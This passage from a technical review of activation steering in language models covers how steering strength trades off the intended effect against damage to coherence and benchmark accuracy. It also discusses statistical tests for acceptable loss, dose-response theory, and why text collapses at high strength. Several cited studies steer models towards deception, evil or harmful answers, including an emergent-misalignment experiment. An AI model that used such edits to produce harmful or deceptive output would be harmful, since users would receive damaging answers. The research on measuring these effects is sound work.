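KL crosses 0.1 between α = 20 and α = 25. It grows almost exactly with the square of α, so the crossing is near 23. Random directions produced more than half as much KL without making the model follow the document, which is another sign that KL can't separate the intended effect from other effects.

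The KL threshold of 0.1 was used for screening refusal directions, and the same KL may do a different amount of harm in another model or task. Gupta and Gupta's data allow a partial check. Without the document, the model's accuracy stayed at 31% to 32% up to α = 25, then fell to 29.8% at α = 30 and 28.2% at α = 40. These differences are small enough to be partly chance, but they give no sign that 0.1 was too lenient for this edit. The limit also had little effect on the result. The edit achieved 35% of the gain from fine-tuning the model on preferred answers at α = 20, and raising the limit to 0.2 would have allowed α = 30 and 40% of the gain.

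Limits on coherence vary more. Heyman and Vandeputte compare steering methods at an average coherence of 80 out of 100. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit for two competing methods at 50 out of 100, with a 5% tolerance. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers the style of a story, accepts settings with an average above 2.5 on its own scale. These studies use different judges and prompts, so a coherence of 80 in one may not be equivalent to 80 in another.

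An average can also hide complete failures. Coherence averages 80 whether every answer scores 80 or four in five score 100 and the rest score 0. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of the features behind misbehaviour that spreads after narrow fine-tuning, avoids this by limiting the model's incoherence score to 10%.

Another approach ties the limit to the unedited model, for example by allowing average coherence to fall by one standard deviation. Suppose unedited answers average 90 with a standard deviation of 8, so the limit is 82. This is generous, because if the scores follow a bell curve, an average edited answer at the limit is worse than about 84% of unedited ones. If the standard deviation instead describes how much the average varies between repeated runs of 100 answers, it is only 0.8 and the limit is 89.2. A report that applies this rule therefore has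 to state which standard deviation it uses.

Researchers can also set the limit at the coherence that prompting achieves, since a prompt is the usual alternative to editing. Heyman and Vandeputte also compare methods at the average coherence of answers to prompts that ask for the same trait, which was a stricter limit than 80. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding a difference of means reached a trait score of 74.8 at a coherence of 80, slightly above the 71.6 that prompting achieved. At the coherence of the prompted answers, it reached only 34.8, well below prompting.

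This limit makes practical sense because there is little reason to accept extra damage for an effect that a sentence in the prompt could produce. However, prompts can also cause damage. In a test of following formatting instructions, adding the instruction to the prompt lowered the coherence of Phi-3-mini from 92.4 to 84.6. An edit that lowered coherence by the same amount would do no more damage than the prompt, but it would still do more than using neither. The limit also cannot be set when no prompt produces the effect.

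### Showing that a loss is small enough

Evaluators often accept a loss if it is not statistically significant, but this makes small tests easy to pass. If a model gets about 40% of 100 questions right, a 13-point drop would usually not be significant.

Gupta and Gupta's benchmark results at α = 20 show the problem on a larger test. Accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions fell from 0.423 to 0.400, which they report as not significant. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

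√(0.423 × 0.577 / 1000 + 0.400 × 0.600 / 1000) ≈ 0.022

The observed change is −0.023, a loss of 2.3 points. The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from a loss of 6.6 points to a gain of 2.0 points. The data are therefore compatible with no change, but also with a loss of 6 points.

In a non-inferiority test, the evaluator instead checks whether the loss is smaller than a margin fixed before seeing the results. The edit passes only if the whole interval for the loss is below that margin. With a margin of 5 points, the edit fails on MMLU because the interval extends to a loss of 6.6. The true loss may still be below 5 points, but the test can't rule out a larger one. On ARC, a set of school science questions, accuracy went from 0.754 to 0.752, also on 1,000 questions. The interval extends only to a loss of 4.0 points, so the edit passes.

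The MMLU calculation ignores the fact that both versions of the model can answer the same questions. A paired analysis uses only the questions on which the edit changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse, and its interval is narrower when few answers change. The last three rows below are invented, but all keep the observed fall of 2.3 points:

| MMLU analysis | 95% interval, in points | Loss under 5 points shown? |
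| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaired, 1,000 questions | −6.6 to +2.0 | No |
| Paired, 87 answers lost and 64 gained | −4.7 to +0.1 | Yes |
| Paired, 137 answers lost and 114 gained | −5.4 to +0.8 | No |
| Unpaired, 3,000 questions | −4.8 to +0.2 | Yes |

With 1,000 questions, the paired test would pass if no more than about 190 answers had changed. That number can't be worked out from the published accuracies, so it helps to report lost and gained answers separately. Gupta and Gupta do this for the intended effect. At α = 20, the edit helped on 10.2% of 137 questions and hurt on none, though with a sample of that size the true rate of harm could still be about 2%.

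The margin also needs a justification. Gupta and Gupta used a margin of 4.4 points to test whether some forms of training had a negligible effect. Another form of training had produced a gain of that size over its control, so the margin matched a difference they already considered meaningful. For damage, the margin should depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do. In a system that reads chest X-rays, a loss of five points could mean 50 more errors in every 1,000 scans.

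## How the intended effect and the damage change as strength grows

The faster an edit's damage grows with strength, the lower the strength at which it reaches the damage limit. The edit is worth using only if it has produced enough of the intended effect by that point. Pharmacologists compare the benefits and harms of drug doses in the same way, and some steering researchers have borrowed their vocabulary.

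### Baseline, ceiling, slope and EC50

A dose-response curve plots an outcome against strength. For the intended effect, it is often S-shaped: nearly flat at first, then steep, then nearly flat again. Four numbers describe such a curve. The baseline b is the outcome at zero strength, and the ceiling c is the level that the outcome approaches at high strength. The EC50 is the strength at which the outcome is halfway between the two, and the slope s sets how sharply it climbs. The four-parameter logistic formula combines them:

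y = b + (c − b) / (1 + (EC50/α)^s)

Suppose 5% of answers mention the concept without any edit, the ceiling is 85%, the EC50 is 10 and the slope is 3. At α = 20, (10/20)³ is 0.125, so y = 5 + 80/1.125, or about 76%. At α = 10, y is 45%, and at α = 40, y is 84%. Doubling the strength from 10 to 20 adds 31 percentage points, and doubling it again adds only 8.

Potency describes where the curve sits on the strength axis, so an edit with a lower EC50 is more potent. Efficacy describes how high the curve goes. In this invented comparison, both edits have a baseline of 5% and a slope of 3:

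| Edit | EC50 | Ceiling | Effect at α = 8 | Effect at α = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 60% | 49% | 60% |
| B | 15 | 95% | 17% | 85% |

A is more potent and B has higher efficacy. An evaluator who tested only α = 8 would prefer A, and one who tested only α = 30 would prefer B. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found the same problem in measured curves for edits used in both chat and agent tasks. In all five comparisons, whether the edit worked better in chat or agent tasks depended on the strength.

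An EC50 in raw α has all the problems of raw multipliers. In Pinto's chat tests, it was 4.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2,320 for Gemma 3 12B. The logistic formula also assumes that the outcome moves in only one direction as strength grows. In one of Pinto's agent tests, the response rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 and fell to −0.005 at 43, after the text had become incoherent. The fitted curve sloped downwards and put the EC50 at 37, beyond the collapse. Pinto excluded that result. Plotting the raw points exposes this kind of error, which a table of fitted EC50s would hide.

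### Why the effect tends to be S-shaped

The S-shape follows if an edit changes log-odds at a steady rate. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. Suppose the probability of showing a concept is 5% at α = 0, and each unit of α adds 0.5 to the log-odds. The probability is then 28% at α = 4, 74% at α = 8 and 96% at α = 12. Each of these steps adds 2 to the log-odds, but the probability rises most in the middle one. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives this pattern from the linear representation hypothesis and reports it in models steered towards different personas.

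Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a similar curve without assuming that the steering vector is the concept's true direction. They analyse a simplified model that stores one activation vector h for each context, meaning the tokens so far. A matrix W converts h into a score for every possible next token, and a standard function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The model has no attention, later layers or normalisation. The analysis makes four assumptions:

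- Every token belongs to exactly one concept, and all the tokens in a context belong to the same concept.
- A next token's probability depends only on whether it shares the context's concept, and is higher if it does.
- The model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.
- The steering vector is a difference of means between contexts with the target concept and an equal number without it.

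Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of tokens. But these assumptions make the effect of steering exactly solvable. Adding αv to h multiplies the probability p(z) of each token z by a factor and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

M(z) is the average log probability of z after contexts with the target concept, minus its average after the other contexts. M(z) is positive for the target concept's tokens and zero or negative for all others.

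Their illustration uses lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters as three concepts. In an invented example with four tokens, the probabilities of "a", "b", "A" and "ω" are 5%, 5%, 80% and 10% after an uppercase context, and 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% after a lowercase context. By the formula, steering from uppercase to lowercase with α = 1 therefore multiplies the four probabilities by 12, 4, 1/8 and 1.

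| Token | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "a" (target) | 5.0% | 26.4% | 60.0% | 88.8% | 96.3% |
| "b" (target) | 5.0% | 15.2% | 20.0% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| "ω" | 10.0% | 15.2% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| "A" | 80.0% | 43.1% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Target total | 10.0% | 41.6% | 80.0% | 98.6% | 99.9% |

The probabilities of "b" and "ω" rise and then fall. A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of the model's current predictions. Steering moves probability to tokens with high M, which raises that average until it exceeds the M of almost every token. It passes the M of "ω" near α = 0.5 and that of "b" near α = 0.9. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that tokens outside the target concept always peak before those inside it. Tokens with the highest M, such as "a", only rise, and those with the lowest, such as "A", only fall.

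The target concept's total probability never falls, even though the probability of "b" does. Its log-odds rise at a rate equal to the average M of the target tokens minus the average M of the others, and this difference is always positive. If the rate were constant, the curve would be exactly logistic. In the example, the log-odds rise by 3.6 over the first unit of α, 2.9 over the second and 2.5 over the third, so the curve is a slightly stretched S.

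If all of a concept's tokens have lower M than every other token, its probability falls throughout as strength grows. If a concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M, its probability approaches zero, according to the theorem and proof in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' paper, although they write that it returns to its unsteered value. The example agrees with the theorem, since the probability of "ω" is back at 10% when α = 1 but falls to 0.1% by α = 3.

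### Why damage starts slowly

The same formula shows how cross-entropy, the model's average loss on real text, responds to steering. The loss on one token z is −ln p_α(z), which equals

−ln p(z) − αM(z) + ln Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

Because the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly, each token z follows the context with probability p(z). Averaging with those probabilities, written E, gives the increase in loss:

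ΔCE = ln E[e^(αM)] − αE[M]

For small α, the first term is approximately αE[M] + ½α²Var(M), where Var is the variance. The two terms in αE[M] cancel, leaving

ΔCE ≈ ½α²Var(M)

Taimeskhanov and colleagues average this over contexts to get the result for the whole training set. Intuitively, a perfectly trained model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. A small step in any direction therefore barely raises the loss, and doubling that step about quadruples the increase.

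In the letter example, the variance is about 1.70. At α = 0.1, the quadratic approximation gives an increase of 0.0085, and the exact value is 0.0093. At α = 0.5, it gives 0.21, but the exact value is 0.31, so the approximation holds only near zero.

For a perfectly trained model, this increase in loss equals the KL divergence from the unedited to the edited predictions. KL grows with the square of a small change whether or not the model is well trained, which explains why the KL that Gupta and Gupta measured grew almost exactly with the square of α.

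### What the quadratic result leaves out

When α is small, the losses on individual tokens change roughly in proportion to it, but the increases and decreases nearly cancel, so the average loss changes little. At α = 0.1 in the example, the average loss has risen by less than 0.01, but the probability of "A" has already dropped from 80% to 75%. A measure of one kind of output, such as how often the model refuses a request, can therefore change in proportion to α from the start. Ong and colleagues fitted straight lines to their 67 behaviour scores, which can capture proportional changes like these but would miss much of a purely quadratic effect.

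Accuracy can follow a different pattern. If the model always gives its most likely token, its answer in the example stays "A" until α reaches about 0.61, then switches to "a". On a benchmark, each question can have its own switching point, so the accuracy curve depends on how many questions had two almost equally likely top answers before the edit.

The flat start also requires a perfectly trained model and test text with the same mix as the training text. If the test text contains more of the target concept than the training text, a weak edit can lower the loss, because it raises the probability of the tokens that actually come next. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades global performance, but their proof supports this only for average loss on the training data near zero strength.

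### Why weak edits can be cheap

If the effect grows in proportion to α and the damage in proportion to α², halving the strength halves the effect but leaves only a quarter of the damage. This is consistent with the earlier algebra, in which the unwanted shifts in the activation grow in proportion to α, but a well-trained model's average loss grows with the square of those shifts.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, made this argument two years before Taimeskhanov and colleagues, who describe their own result as the first theoretical account of how a performance measure varies with strength. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1. They assume that steering separates good answers from bad ones at the final layer, and prove that the score is at least

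tanh(kα + arctanh(B₀))

where B₀ is the unsteered score and k depends on the model and the vector. The function tanh is a logistic curve stretched to run from −1 to +1. On questions unrelated to the behaviour, they treat the edit as random noise in the scores of the likeliest tokens. The resulting upper bound on the probability of a correct answer falls with the square of the strength near zero.

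An upper bound on performance can't show that a weak edit is safe, because the true performance may be well below the bound. The paper's experiments on two versions of Llama 2 13B provide better evidence. They steered the models on harmfulness and racism, then measured the probability of correct answers to MMLU questions. A strength of 2.5 was enough to change the behaviour score from negative to positive, with only a modest loss on MMLU. Performance on both MMLU and a programming test peaked near zero strength and fell along a roughly parabolic curve.

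A weak edit is useful only if the effect has started to grow at that strength. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 5% to 28%, but raises one of 0.1% to only 0.7%. Wolf and colleagues note the same limitation for behaviours that the unsteered model almost never shows. This may also be why Louapre's edit had no obvious effect on the business question at α = 8, since the unedited model had almost no tendency to mention the Eiffel Tower there. In such cases, damage grows over a range of strengths before the effect is large enough to see.

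### Why damage levels off at extreme strength

In the simplified model, the loss eventually grows in proportion to α, without limit. Real transformers behave differently because they normalise activations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for a vector added at every token position. The residual stream at the last layer is the sum of the original activation, αv, and everything the later blocks add. Each block normalises its input before using it, so what it adds stays within a fixed size however large α becomes, and αv dominates the sum when α is very large.

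A final normalisation then removes most of the information about length and keeps the direction, which is now almost exactly that of v. The model therefore produces the same next-token probabilities for every prompt. Raising α further changes them very little, so the cross-entropy levels off. The damage curve is flat at these strengths because the edit has already overridden the prompt and can do little further damage. An evaluator who sampled only very high strengths might mistake this flatness for stability.

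### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and flattery. For each concept, they built the steering vector from 500 texts that expressed it and 500 that didn't. To measure how often the concept appeared, they generated 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength and used Gemma 3 12B to classify whether each answer expressed the concept. They measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text.

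The results for single tokens and for cross-entropy matched the theory well. The probability of most tracked tokens rose and then fell as strength grew, while that of a few kept rising. Cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero and levelled off at high strength in every model. As the theory predicts, the tokens that dominated at high strength had the most extreme M when the edit was at the last layer, but this generally did not hold when it was at a middle layer. MMLU scores for the "evil" edit fell as strength grew.

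The S-shape was less reliable. The main results were mostly S-shaped, and the researchers describe the prediction as "more often true than false" across their additional tests. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, erratic for early layers, and less consistent for Llama 2 than for the other models.

Some curves rose, dipped and rose again. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that when Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the early rise came from answers with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. A stricter judge prompt, with examples of what shouldn't count, removed most of the early peak, so part of the dip was a judging error. In other cases, a punctuation mark became the most likely token over some range of strengths, and the model's output did move away from the concept. A small base model used as the judge gave unreliable curves, while three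 instruction-tuned judges gave similar ones.

### Why the measured concept can fall when the theory has it rising

The theory predicts that the target concept keeps rising with strength, but judges often report less of it at high strength. Both can be right, because the theory concerns the total probability of the concept's tokens at one step, while a judge reads a whole answer. In the letter example at α = 3, the target concept has a probability of 99.9%, of which 96.3% belongs to "a". A model with those probabilities would write almost nothing but "a". A judge looking for a meaningful expression of the concept could reasonably score that output as zero, even though it is full of the concept's tokens.

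The judge in these tests was told to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. This makes the test close to the theoretical quantity, and it probably helps the curves stay high at strengths where the text has degenerated. A judge that requires a sensible answer would give a curve that rises and then falls. To check whether the score falls because the text has degenerated or because the push towards the concept has weakened, the evaluator can also record the probability of the concept's tokens. If that probability stays high while the score falls, the cause is degenerated text.

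A quality measure can also improve while the text gets worse. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) compared text generated at two strengths, one ten times the other. At the higher strength, the perplexity of GPT-2's text, scored by another language model, rose from 29.8 to 52.1. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, perplexity fell from 60.5 to 19.6 because the model was repeating itself, even though the text had become worse.

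### Why text collapses abruptly

The quadratic rule describes small strengths and the levelling-off describes extreme ones, but neither explains why coherent text can turn into nonsense over a short range of strengths in between. A common explanation is that the edit moves activations out of the region seen in training. Researchers often call this region the activation manifold, a thin and possibly curved surface inside the activation space.

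Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn this idea into a formula. They compare the probabilities of two fixed answers, one expressing the concept and the other its opposite. The answers' relative probabilities measure the model's preference, and their combined probability measures utility, meaning how well the model can still produce a valid answer. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, the log-odds of preference rose in a straight line as strength increased, then bent, then flattened. Utility peaked near zero strength and declined on both sides.

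They model both curves with a validity factor, which shrinks as the edit moves away from the manifold:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here α₀ is the strength at which the edited activation is closest to the manifold, L sets how far the activation can go before validity drops, and p sets how fast validity drops. The shift in preference log-odds is roughly proportional to α · D(α), where D(α) is validity. With α₀ = 0, L = 100 and p = 1, validity is 0.8 at α = 5, 0.5 at α = 10 and 0.2 at α = 20, so the product rises from 4 to 5 and then falls back to 4. Under this formula, the preference itself can weaken at high strength, which cannot happen in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' model.

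Most of the fits explain more than 95% of the variation in the measured curves. But the preference formula has up to nine adjustable numbers, which makes a smooth curve easy to fit. Xu and colleagues also infer validity from the curves instead of measuring the distance to a manifold, so a good fit doesn't show that leaving the manifold causes the damage.

Studies of activation geometry give more direct support. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) estimated distances between activations along the curved surface and found that many were much longer than the straight-line distances. They then compared straight edits with edits that followed the curve on artificial curved datasets. On the most curved data, the curved edits strayed about a third as far from the surface as the straight ones. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and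 Behavior* (2026) ran a similar test on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Edits along the curve moved the model's answers smoothly from one day to the next, while straight edits produced output patterns unlike those of the unedited model.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, an edited activation almost never exactly matches one that a prompt could produce. This is true even of weak edits that work well, so leaving the set of natural activations can't fully explain the damage. The damage must also depend on how far the edit moves the activation, or in which direction.

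Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, explains collapse by distance alone, using edits that add the output direction of a single neuron. This direction is usually at right angles to the activation, in which case the cosine between the edited activation and the added vector is ρ/√(1 + ρ²), where the relative strength ρ is the length of the added vector divided by that of the original activation. Because later layers normalise their input, this angle determines how much of the original activation they still receive. In seven of the eight models Liu tested, text collapsed at an average relative strength of about 1.4 to 1.8.

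Gemma 3 4B was the exception, at 0.31. Liu attributes this to its activations, whose length comes almost entirely from one dimension. A vector that is short compared with the whole activation can still be large compared with all the other dimensions, which may hold most of the useful information. This explanation is plausible but depends on a single model. Across all eight models, the correlation between such concentration and fragility was not statistically significant.

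Liu also says that collapse is abrupt because the added direction suddenly dominates, but the cosine given by the formula rises gradually, from 0.71 at ρ = 1 to 0.83 at ρ = 1.5 and 0.89 at ρ = 2. Something else must make the collapse abrupt. Repetition is a likely cause, because it reinforces itself and a small increase in strength can be enough to start a loop.

The distance an edit moves the activation also does not predict the kind of damage it causes. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares suppressing one SAE feature with suppressing features jointly. Both edits turned the activation by the same angle and lengthened it by similar factors, 1.57 and 1.50, but the single edit produced filler about strategy and the joint edit produced placeholder text. Random edits with the same angle and length rarely produced the placeholders, so the direction of the edit mattered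 as well as its size.

Activations can also move inwards during collapse. *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models* (2026) steered a model that writes protein sequences towards solubility. Predicted solubility rose from 0.12 to 0.38, while a structure predictor's confidence that the protein would fold fell from 0.66 to 0.32. The activations moved towards the average for natural proteins until they looked like those for random sequences. An alarm for activations unusually far from the average would have missed this. Evaluators can use distance in activation space as an early warning, but they still have to measure damage in the output.

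## How wide the useful range of strengths is

Papers on steering often report a narrow "sweet spot" between edits that do nothing and edits that ruin the text. Some sweeps do find a narrow range, but others find a broad one, partly because researchers define the range differently and test different strengths.

### Defining the width

A useful range needs a minimum effect as well as a damage limit. If E(α) is the intended effect and D(α) is the damage, the useful range contains every strength for which

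E(α) ≥ minimum effect and D(α) ≤ damage limit

When effect and damage only rise with strength, the useful range runs from α_low, where the effect reaches the required minimum, to α_high, where the damage reaches its limit. If α_low is greater than α_high, there is no useful range.

Like any raw multiplier, the difference α_high − α_low depends on the length of the steering vector. Halving that length doubles the difference but leaves the ratio α_high/α_low unchanged. A ratio of 2 means that an evaluator can double the strength of the weakest useful edit before it does too much damage.

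In an invented example, the effect follows the earlier dose-response curve with a baseline of 5%, a ceiling of 85%, an EC50 of 10 and a slope of 3. Benchmark accuracy falls by 0.02α² percentage points. The useful range is then:

| Minimum effect | Damage limit of 2 points | Damage limit of 5 points | Damage limit of 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 6.9 to 10.0 | 6.9 to 15.8 | 6.9 to 22.4 |
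| 45% | 10.0 only | 10.0 to 15.8 | 10.0 to 22.4 |
| 65% | None | 14.4 to 15.8 | 14.4 to 22.4 |

The ratio is 3.2 in the top right corner and 1.1 in the middle of the bottom row, although the edit is the same throughout. The damage limit affects α_high most when damage grows slowly. If damage grows with α², doubling the limit raises α_high by about 41%. If the text collapses abruptly, strict and lenient coherence limits give nearly the same α_high.

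A sweep can also miss the useful range altogether, so a feature that can't be steered at any tested strength may still have one. *Look Before You Steer* applied the same set of strengths at several layers. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the activation norm was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, and the features that had seemed steerable no longer did at the deeper layer. In a 9-billion-parameter model, most features at layer 36 needed a higher strength than any in the set.

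### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) studies 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics. The researchers added each feature to Claude 3 Sonnet at nine strengths between −20 and 20. They measured damage to the model's capabilities with MMLU and with PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge, and estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question.

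The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) reports that, for all 29 features, MMLU accuracy was highest between strengths of −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was mostly the same on PubMedQA. The appendix also shows Claude's completions of "I asked the nurse a question, and" at different strengths. Without the edit, Claude offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With a feature for awareness of gender bias set to 5, it gave one ending with "she" and a comment on the history of nursing. At 12, it ignored the sentence and talked about elementary school teachers.

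The researchers were surprised that so many features shared a range. The wide spacing of the sweep may explain part of the agreement. Nine strengths spread over 40 units are 5 units apart on average, so a feature that starts causing harm at 6 could look the same as one that starts at 9. Ten samples per question also leave enough noise to hide a small loss.

Strengths from −5 to 5 are tolerable, but they aren't all useful, because the range includes zero, where the edit has no effect. Effects within the range varied widely. Moving a pro-life feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Moving an immigration feature over the same range changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%, while the pro-life feature changed that share by 21.6%. If an edit needed an effect of at least 10% to be useful, the immigration feature would have no useful range on this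 measure, even though it passed the same accuracy checks.

MMLU also does not measure changes in bias. Moving the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13% on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social biases. If age bias rises steadily, it rises by 1.3% per unit of strength. An evaluator who accepted a change in age bias of at most 3% from the unedited model would be limited to strengths between about −2.3 and 2.3, less than half the range based on MMLU.

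Prompts can have off-target effects too. Claude chose 16.3% of the anti-immigration answers when Durmus et al. told it to support abortion rights in general, and 51.5% when they told it to oppose abortion in general.

### One feature in Llama 3.1 8B

The useful range was much narrower in the Eiffel Tower experiment, which added one SAE feature at layer 15 and tested each strength on 50 prompts, with answers of up to 256 tokens. Weak edits barely changed the answers. As the tower began to appear in the answers, fluency and relevance to the instruction dropped abruptly. At still higher strengths, the concept score also fell because the answers had become strings of repeated letters.

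The change came at a strength of about half the length of a typical activation. In this model, an activation's length is roughly equal to its layer number, so it is about 15 at layer 15. The strengths of 8 and 11 in the earlier example are therefore relative strengths of about 0.53 and 0.73. Each worked on only one of the two prompts, though a strength in between might have worked on both.

Even the best strength gave poor results. On 400 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens, the edited model did worse than an unedited model that had instructions to mention the tower in every answer. All scores run from 0 to 2:

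| Measure | Edited model | Prompted model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept | 1.03 | Higher |
| Relevance to the instruction | 1.35 | Higher |
| Fluency | 0.78 | 1.55 |
| Harmonic mean of the three | 0.44 | 1.67 |

An evaluator who required an average fluency of 1.5 would have found no useful range, because every strength that met this requirement was too weak to introduce the tower into the text.

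These results are hard to reconcile with those from Claude, where Templeton and colleagues could clamp features to between 5 and 10 times their highest observed activation. For the Eiffel Tower feature, whose highest activation was 4.77, that range would be about 24 to 48, but anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish, and the best strength was only about twice the highest activation. A larger model might tolerate stronger edits, or the bridge feature's highest activation might have been small compared with the whole activation vector. The damage measures also differ. A multiple-choice answer can be too short for much repetition to build up, while the Eiffel Tower answers ran to hundreds of tokens.

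The narrow range in Llama was measured for one concept at one layer of one fairly small model. A larger model doesn't necessarily have a wider range. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) edited the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B to make it give harmful answers. At α = 1, all 313 answers were coherent, but only one was harmful. At α = 3, 63 were coherent, and at α = 5, four were. Any strength that keeps most answers coherent and makes many of them harmful would have to lie between 1 and 3. Editing 16 layers at once may have narrowed the range, because the added vectors build up in the residual stream.

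### Why one strength may not work on every prompt

Each prompt has its own useful range. Suppose prompt A works from 6 to 9, prompt B from 7 to 12 and prompt C from 10 to 14. No strength works on all three, so the success rate never exceeds two thirds. This happens even though the top of each range is at least 1.4 times the bottom. A low peak in an average curve can therefore mean that the prompts need different strengths, rather than that each one is hard to steer.

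*Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) states the problem formally for diffusion language models, which refine a passage over several steps instead of writing it one token at a time. If the most resistant example needs a higher strength than coherence allows, no constant strength can succeed on every example, which follows almost directly from the definitions. The paper adds that examples already leaning towards the target lose coherence first, because a strength high enough for the resistant ones overshoots on them. Timing makes the problem worse because a constant edit has to take effect within the limited number of steps before the answer is fixed. The slower the answer responds to the edit, the more strength this requires.

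Steering moves some samples in the wrong direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) built vectors from seven types of prompt and tested them on 500 samples per dataset. The average effect was in the intended direction for every type, but 29% to 43% of the samples moved the opposite way. On individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. Raising the strength may push these samples further from the target, so they may have no useful range in the intended direction.

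The best evidence on how much prompts matter comes from Fan, Cheng and colleagues' *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026). They steered three models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, producing 1.42 million answers. A judge model labelled each answer as under-steered, successful or over-steered, and human annotators largely agreed with its labels. Fan and colleagues excluded any prompt-concept pair for which the answer without steering already counted as a success.

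As strength increased, success rose and then fell in all three models. The position and width of the successful range differed greatly between concepts, and some concepts went from under-steered to over-steered with a small change in α. The prompt also mattered, but less than the concept. All the prompts came from one set of general instructions, so a more varied set might show larger differences. The models were also small, with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters.

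### Whether the width belongs to the concept or to the edit

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviours in five groups: personas (such as pirates), personality traits, misbehaviour (such as deception), formatting habits and public figures. They added a difference-of-means vector at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, at strengths from 1 to 20. As strength increased, behaviour scores rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

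Bas and Novak report that personas and formatting habits reached the highest peaks in this sweep. Personality traits and misbehaviour peaked lower and declined sooner, and public figures did worst. Their comparison with prompting gives a different order:

| Behaviour type | Average score with steering | Average score with prompting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misbehaviour | 71.3 | 69.4 |
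| Personas | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Public figures do badly in both analyses, which fits Bas and Novak's explanation that a vector can change a model's manner more easily than it can supply facts about a person's life. The other rankings are less certain. The behaviour scores also don't measure coherence, which averaged 49.3 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

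Fan and colleagues found that formatting was the hardest type to steer. For Gemma 2 2B with differences of means, the success rate over the whole sweep was 12% for surface features such as emojis and capital letters, 30% for behaviours such as asking a clarifying question, and 27% for personas and topics. Surface features succeeded about half as often as the middle group in all six combinations of model and vector type. A low rate can mean that the useful range is narrow or that few prompts respond at any strength. Either way, the result conflicts with the high peaks that Bas and Novak report for formatting.

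In both studies, a behaviour that is hard to steer might just have a poor vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* partly tests this by building several vectors for each dataset. The vectors pointed in different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, but datasets that were hard to steer with one vector tended to be hard to steer with all of them. The behaviour itself therefore seems to matter as well as the choice of vector, though this experiment measured the size of the effect and not the width of the useful range of strengths.

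Liu suggests, based on edits to single neurons, that the lower edge of the range depends on the behaviour and the upper edge largely on the model's activations. Liu measures both edges as the cosine between the edited activation and the added vector. For changes such as switching from English to Chinese, the lower edge is about 0.3, which corresponds to a relative strength of 0.31. For refusal it is about 0.45, or a relative strength of 0.50. Qwen and Llama models collapse at a relative strength of about 1.4 to 1.7, so the strongest tolerable edit is about five times the weakest useful one for a language switch, and about three times for refusal.

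Gemma collapses at a strength of about 0.31, which leaves almost no useful range for the language switch and none for refusal. The same behaviour can therefore have a wide useful range in one model and none in another.

Liu's ranges are wide partly because the damage check is lenient. It tests for repeated word pairs or, in Chinese, too little variety of characters, so it would pass fluent text that ignored the question. The method is also weak at predicting which new neurons have a useful range. It classified 11 of 15 correctly, but always guessing the more common answer would have given 10 correct.

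Some of the apparent differences between edits come from the units used to measure strength. Fan and colleagues had to use α values about 20 times larger for probe vectors than for differences of means in two of their models. Relative strength removes such differences, but Wu, Zhao and Chen measured strength in units of activation length and still found that the effect peaked at different strengths in different models.

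### Edits that might widen the range

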